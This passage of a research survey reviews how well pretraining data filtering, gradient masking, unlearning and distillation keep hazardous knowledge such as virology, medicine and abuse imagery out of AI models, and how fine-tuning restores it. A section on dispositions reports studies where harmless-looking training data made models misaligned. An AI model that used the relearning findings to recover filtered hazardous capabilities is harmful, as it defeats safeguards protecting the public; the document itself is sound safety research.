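Rathi and Radford compared filters across model sizes by calculating how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's performance on medical text. Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have prediction errors on medical text of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and a filtered model trained with 100 units has an error of 3.5. An unfiltered model needs only 10 units to reach the same error, so the slowdown is 100/10, or tenfold.

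For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. In this series, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so these figures can also be expressed as model sizes. The largest model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters after document filtering, and about as well as one with 22 million after token removal. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to rest on extending the trend below the measured sizes, though the large difference between the two methods does not depend on that extension.

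Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But they measure how little medicine the model learned during pretraining on filtered text, not how hard it would be to teach the model the subject afterwards.

Fine-tuning on medical papers tests that directly, and the differences there were much smaller. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter models to the unfiltered model's error, Rathi and Radford needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU. They needed 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. RMU looked best before fine-tuning, when its error was about three times that of token removal, but most of this advantage disappeared within a few steps. RMU's resistance to fine-tuning also declined faster than filtering's as models grew.

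### Recognising medicine without knowing it

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medicine well enough to refuse questions about it. Linear probes separated medical tokens from others only slightly less well in filtered models than in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

How well a model learned to refuse depended on the filter. The model with token removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

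Rathi and Radford think that the filtered models detect unfamiliar text. A model that has almost never processed the word "catheter" can represent it as different from everything else without representing what the word means. In a further test that fits this explanation, probes on small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers, although probes on the same models separated both from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model did.

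Recognizing a harmful concept therefore does not require much knowledge of it, but recognition without that knowledge is coarse. A probe on such a model might flag all of virology, so a service that wants to allow questions about vaccines and block questions about weapons would need a second model that can distinguish the two.

### Collecting the knowledge in one part of the network

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but this also removes more of what the model should learn.

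*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that depends less on labels. The model trains on all the data, but the developer controls which part of the network learns from which text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant that reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently.

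- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly harmless passes through with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains everything in the usual way.

After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero, and releases the rest.

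The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved part has learned some of the subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had used a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

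They also trained a masked model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, targeting biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model. Fine-tuning then restored each model's knowledge of biology to the level of a model trained without any filter.

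| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered and masked models thus needed roughly two thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model originally had available, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. The two-thirds figure is close to what the relearning criterion requires, especially since a model that is already good at English should learn biology faster than one that starts from scratch.

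Masking slowed training on general text by the equivalent of 5–6% of the compute. One training run gives the developer a complete model for trusted users, which must be kept secure, and a reduced model for release. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured prediction error instead of dangerous abilities. They expect the reduced model to use knowledge from its prompt, just as a model trained on filtered data does.

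### Suppressing the subject while the model learns

A filter gives the model no signal about the material it removes. The August 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted that unlearning methods still resist tampering poorly and suggested running them for longer or during pretraining. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported in *DETER* that they had tested unlearning during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens in the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

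They compared this with document filtering alone, token removal alone, and document filtering followed by RMU. The table gives how many thousand tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model to the same error as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
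| Token removal | 160 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 390 | 470 | 1,580 | 2,090 |

Gradient ascent did little harm to general ability here, although it often ruins a model that has already been trained. At the largest model size, the error on ordinary text was 0.01 higher than an unfiltered model's, while token removal and RMU each raised it by 0.06. The harm to biology, the most closely related subject that the model was meant to retain, was somewhat greater than with document filtering alone but less than with the other two methods.

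A model that has never been trained on medicine meets the criterion for removal, and the DETER model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model to learn the subject. Suppression during pretraining therefore seems to make the subject harder to learn as well as keeping it out, which supports the point by Rosati and colleagues that relearning speed depends on more than missing knowledge. This advantage may not last. In the longest fine-tuning runs, which used an amount of text equal to 0.08% of pretraining, the DETER model answered medical questions at least as well as the model trained with token removal.

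### Why the recovery figures differ so much

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, brought Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model to the level of an unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues needed around 90 million tokens for a smaller model, and *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 305 million.

Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine mostly from educational web pages, but they measured its error on research papers. A filtered model that trains on such papers quickly picks up their style and vocabulary, so it can match the unfiltered model's average error before it has learned many of the facts. Shilov and colleagues trained, fine-tuned and tested on the same kind of Wikipedia articles, which makes the comparison fairer to the unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, which a model cannot answer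 just by imitating the style of a paper.

The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the test. It was 1.5-fold for document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment, about sevenfold in Shilov and colleagues', and more than tenfold in *Deep Ignorance*, which compared filtering with circuit breaking. A developer who wants to know how long a filter would delay somebody should test the model with questions about the knowledge itself, because average error on text may make the filter look weaker than it is.

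### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Each of these methods requires the developer to choose the unwanted subject before or during pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that works after pretraining. They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject has actually lost that knowledge.

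Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model, called the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two were nearly indistinguishable on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. A model that has learned a skill can therefore be trained to behave like one that never did and still relearn the skill quickly.

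One possible remedy is to apply ordinary unlearning, which hides the knowledge, and then train a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model learns from outputs that no longer show the knowledge, and it does not inherit the hidden vectors that may still contain it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, some copies relearned the knowledge nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Copies resisted relearning less when the unlearning had worked badly, as RMU did on arithmetic.

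Starting from random weights wastes everything the old model knew, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging it only partly. The new model starts from

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where θ_unlearned holds the weights after unlearning, N is random noise and β sets its strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. The developer then trains the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the result matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute of retraining. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

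The method was less convincing on Gemma 2 2B, a model that Google had already trained. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but testing it would require something close to a full training run.

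### Cost and timing

The table compares what each approach requires of a developer. The figure for suppression counts one extra step in every 50.

| Approach | When to choose the subject | Extra compute | Text to label | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% | All of it | 6.9 billion |
| Token filtering | Before pretraining | A small fraction | All of it, token by token | 1.8 billion |
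| Gradient masking | Before pretraining | 5–6% | Part of it | 254 million |
| Filtering with suppression | Before pretraining | About 2%, plus filtering | All of it | 1.0 billion |
| Unlearning, then distillation | At any time | 60–80% of retraining | 0.01% | 2 billion, with weaker results |

A developer who has not yet trained the model can filter at almost no extra cost. One who already has a model would have to train another. All the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, which were modest in size, came under a computing contract worth $476,000. Starting the filter partway through pretraining is a poor compromise. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking 40% of the way in, the filter's effect, measured as compute slowdown, was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. The same result helps a developer who wants to add the knowledge back for trusted users, because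 a model that missed the subject early can still learn it late in training.

Filtering also requires a developer to know before training which subjects will be dangerous and to be able to recognise them in the data. If a new danger is discovered after release, the published weights already contain whatever the filter let through. Distillation would let the developer decide later what to leave out, but it produces a new model and cannot recall copies of the old one.

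Large developers have disclosed little about their filters. *Deep Ignorance* noted in August 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford described basic filtering as part of the safety work at most leading laboratories. Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can therefore test those filters against their stated purpose.

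## Which concepts survive data filtering

Developers filter training data in the hope of controlling what a model learns. Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, is a good test of this because its weights are public. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its training data still held more than nine trillion letters of DNA, including the genomes of humans, plants and viruses that infect only bacteria. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, then tested the finished model for knowledge of the excluded viruses.

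### Viruses and their relatives

Evo 2's own ranking of mutations in these viruses by their effect barely matched laboratory measurements, with a correlation of 0.034, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. But a linear probe on the model's frozen vectors reached 0.159, and another probe reached 0.46 for virulence. Wei and colleagues infer that the model probably learned harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter.

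ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses, predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the Evo 2 probe. The control was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on DNA. Evo 2's best probe scored 53% higher than Llama's for mutation effects and 77% higher for virulence.

The control also weakens the conclusion. Llama's probes must have reached correlations of about 0.10 and 0.26, although Llama had never learned the genetics of any virus. More than half of each Evo 2 score could therefore have come from the probe's labelled examples and simple regularities in the sequences, and only the rest is evidence of what Evo 2 had learned. The match with ESM-2 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Evo 2 probe learned from laboratory measurements and ESM-2 made its predictions without any. A fairer comparison would use a version of Evo 2 trained with the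 viruses, which the evaluation did not have.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson add in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a correlation of around 0.2 for mutations is far too low for reliable misuse. The result matters more as evidence about filtering, because a developer who looked only at Evo 2's own predictions would have concluded that the model contained almost no information about these viruses. A simple probe of its vectors gave better predictions.

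Wei and colleagues also trained Evo 2 further on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. When the training and test viruses were species of the same genus, the model soon predicted the test virus about as well as harmless DNA of a kind included in its pretraining data. It did much worse when they came from different genera of the same family. Its average error measure fell by about a fifth in one family and did not fall significantly in the other. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also found that fine-tuning Evo 2 improved its predictions for unseen viruses, though it reached an AUROC of only 0.6 on one misuse-relevant task, where guessing would score 0.5.

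Filtering out a single species gives little protection if its close relatives remain in the training data. Filtering out a broad group works better because the model then has only distant relatives to learn from.

### How much a filtered model can infer

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares ESM-2 models of several sizes trained on all the data with ones trained without viral proteins. The Evo 2 evaluation, which concerned DNA instead of proteins, lacked this kind of comparison. The filtered ESM-2 models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting other proteins as the unfiltered ones.

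The comparison also gives a rough measure of how much a model can infer about viral proteins from other proteins. The correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model. It rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, between the filtered models, whose training data contained no viral proteins. The 36% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

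In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how a mutation affects the virus's fitness. This makes sense if stability depends mostly on chemistry that all proteins share, while fitness depends more on how a particular virus lives. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. When the model had trained without viruses, the probes lost at most 2.8 percentage points of precision on viral proteins, so most of the information they used must have come from other proteins.

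Filtering mostly harmed predictions for one family of viruses, the one the unfiltered models predicted best. For several other families, it barely changed the predictions of mutations, perhaps because the unfiltered model already predicted them poorly. When the researchers removed only some viral families, predictions worsened mostly for those families. This agrees with the poor transfer between distant relatives in Evo 2, and it means a developer has to remove every family that matters.

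Permitted data restored some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins brought it 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the same data also helped the unfiltered model. With both models fine-tuned, the gap between them was 0.091, down from about 0.12, so the permitted data could not replace everything the filter had kept out. The excluded sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model.

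### Concepts made of permitted parts

Image models can combine things they have only seen separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. This makes AI-generated child sexual abuse material hard to prevent by filtering training data. Removing the abuse material itself is necessary but not enough, because a model might combine what it learned about children with what it learned from adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much protection this gives.

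For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in for the material, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. In a collection of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed would amount to millions. The researchers then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and asked people to judge the images the models generated.

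Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but users needed only a few more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Someone needs 6 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per attempt is 40%, and 14 if it is 20%, so halving the rate delays them very little. At a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts. A filter therefore has to make success very rare to protect a service on its own.

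Creţu and colleagues judge that filtering gives limited protection for closed-weight models. They judge that it gives none for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can restore almost all of the lost ability by training the model further. They also found that filtering made models less general. Models trained on one of the filtered datasets had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and filtering changed how models drew mothers. A more precise detector avoided some of these side effects but introduced others. Developers of an earlier image model had removed every picture of a person from its training data, and they could not prompt the model to draw people. A broader filter can evidently work much better against prompts, but very few customers want an image model that cannot draw people.

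The researchers acknowledge that the real material is more complex than their stand-in, a child with glasses, so filtering might make a larger difference there. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a closed-weight service would normally combine it with checks on prompts and pictures.

### The text encoder that the filter never reached

In this study, the researchers trained only each model's denoiser from scratch on filtered data. As is usual for Stable Diffusion, they kept the pretrained text encoder and autoencoder frozen. The text encoder had already learned words for children, and how they relate to words for adults, from unfiltered training. It could therefore give the denoiser an informative vector for a word whose pictures the denoiser had seldom seen. The denoiser could use what it had learned from the pictures that the filter missed and about people in general.

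The study thus reflects how developers build image models, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model trained entirely on filtered data would lack the concept. To approximate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. The model did not produce the character when prompted with its name or with detailed descriptions. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it, including with glasses.

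The model was learning the character for the first time rather than recovering it. This still matters to anyone who publishes weights, because a model that lacks a concept may learn it with little training. The result also suggests a limit to composition, since the model apparently could not assemble this character from parts it knew, even when given a description.

### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

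Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much unsafe content an image model produces when its training data contain none that a detector can find. "Unsafe" covers violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm and several other subjects. They trained models of the same design on up to 8.6 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones, and gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them intended to elicit unsafe images.

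| Training pictures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as collected | 20.6% |
| None flagged by one detector | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four detectors | 13.6% |
| None flagged by one detector, safer text encoder | 9.6% |

Removing every flagged picture from the original training data reduced unsafe outputs by only about a fifth. On ordinary prompts, all the models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, so filtering mattered only when someone was trying to generate them.

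Poor detection explains some of the remainder, since the stricter filter lowered it from 16.6% to 13.6%, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. After strict filtering, a majority of the detectors not used for the filter called only 1% of the remaining pictures unsafe. The training pictures were also AI-generated, but the rate was higher, at 23.1%, when Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with real photographs from the web.

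The text encoder was frozen in these models too, and replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe content made a large difference. But deleting a single "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's vectors, much as a linear eraser would, didn't help. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe content to the denoiser's ability to compose unsafe scenes from safe parts. For example, a model that can draw people, kitchen knives and red stains may be able to draw a stabbing. Their evidence is indirect, because they ruled out some other explanations but did not trace any unsafe picture to its parts.

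### Facts that follow from other facts

Text can also imply something that no document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

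The distances are enough to locate the city. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second normally leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. The model had to do something equivalent with information from thousands of separate documents. Its distances to faraway cities were off by an average of 283 kilometres, but that was often accurate enough to identify a famous city.

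This exposes a gap between what a filter does and what its developer wants. Let F be the fact to keep out and D′ the data that remain. A filter can ensure that no document in D′ states F. To guarantee that no model could learn F, the developer would need

I(D′;F) = 0,

so that the remaining data carry no information about F at all. This is the same condition as perfect erasure, applied to a training set instead of a vector. It is stricter than necessary in practice, because a model may fail to work out something that its data imply.

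In the Paris test, the model already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to connect a new name to it. This makes the result less worrying, because a filter is supposed to keep out knowledge that the model doesn't have from any other source. Two of the other tests come closer to that case. In one, each document recorded a single flip of a coin, and the model learned whether the coin was biased. In the other, each document gave one input and output of an unknown function, and the model could often write down a definition of the function and compute its inverse.

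These rules were simple, and training included many examples aimed at each one. In pretraining data, hints about a hazardous procedure would be much sparser, and the procedure would have many steps. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related kind of inference, in which models use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they meet later.

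Rathi and Radford recall that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their data. When a model knows something that was meant to be filtered out, researchers need to check whether the filter missed a sentence before concluding that the model inferred it.

### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users. A model can learn one even if no document in its training data is about it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Such screens look for concerning content, but a disposition can come from what many individually harmless examples have in common.

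Misalignment can also arise when nobody intends it. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless statements of preference. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers to unrelated questions (5.9%) were misaligned, as judged by another language model. Other researchers had reported a rate of about 4% after training on deliberately flawed code, though the models and data differed, so the similar rates may have different causes. But if aesthetic preferences can have this effect, a developer cannot prevent it by searching the data for malicious text.

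All of these experiments used fine-tuning, in which the model trained only on a narrow dataset. The same examples might have far less influence as a tiny share of a web-sized pretraining dataset, so the experiments are stronger evidence about filtering fine-tuning data than about filtering pretraining data.

### Why filtering worked for biology and medicine

Filtering left the language models in *Deep Ignorance* and in Rathi and Radford's experiments with little knowledge of the filtered subjects. These results fit the observation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. But breadth is only part of the explanation, because filtering pictures of children worked badly even though they are a broad category.

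Whether a concept survives data filtering likely depends on how easily it can be separated from what the model should keep, how much of it can be inferred from the remaining data, and how reliably a filter can label it.

| Concept | Separable | Inferable from the rest | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biology or medicine | Mostly, with some loss of nearby subjects | Little, in the models tested | Good, helped by technical vocabulary |
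| Viral proteins | Yes | Partly, and more from close relatives | Very good, from biological databases |
| Children in pictures | Poorly | Largely, from pictures of adults and missed examples | 94% found, with many false alarms |
| Violent scenes | Poorly | Largely, from harmless parts | Moderate, since people disagree |
| A simple rule behind many examples | Poorly | Yes | Poor, because no document states it |
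| A disposition | Poorly | Sometimes, from harmless examples | Poor |

Label quality alone does not explain why filtering had different results for biology and for pictures of children. The child detector, like the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, missed little but discarded a lot of harmless material. About 35% of the images it flagged contained children.

However, the missed material has very different effects for biology papers and pictures of children. From a missed biology paper, the model learns the facts in that paper but few of the facts in the others. From any missed picture of a child, it learns nearly the same thing, what a child looks like, and it already knows most of that from adults. Creţu and colleagues estimate that about 500,000 such pictures remained in the larger of their datasets after filtering, which was clearly enough for the model to learn the concept. A filter would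 need near-perfect detection to keep out a concept that a model can learn from so few examples.

The labels for viral proteins came from databases that record which organism a protein belongs to, so the filter could miss very little. The models still inferred some properties of the missing proteins, which labelling errors are unlikely to explain. Specialised facts are harder to infer because many of them don't follow from anything else the model has learned. Chemistry constrains the stability of every protein, but a model usually can't deduce the result of a particular experiment it has never read about. Similarly, nothing in the model's training determined what the cartoon character looked like.

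Whether a concept survives filtering also depends on what the model must learn to have it. Predicting a protein's structure, recognising a medical word (as Rathi and Radford's filtered models still could) and separating violent pictures from harmless ones all rely on general regularities, which a model can learn from the remaining data. Reciting a specific protocol requires its details to be in the data. An encoder trained without violent pictures would probably still represent many of them differently from peaceful ones, and a few dozen labelled examples might be enough to find the boundary.

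It is unclear how these results will change with larger models. Better models should be better at inferring what a filter left out, as GPT-4 was in Treutlein and colleagues' tests. But in both the medical and the protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size because the unfiltered models improved more. The largest filtered model in these comparisons had 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to show how much a leading model could infer from the remaining text.
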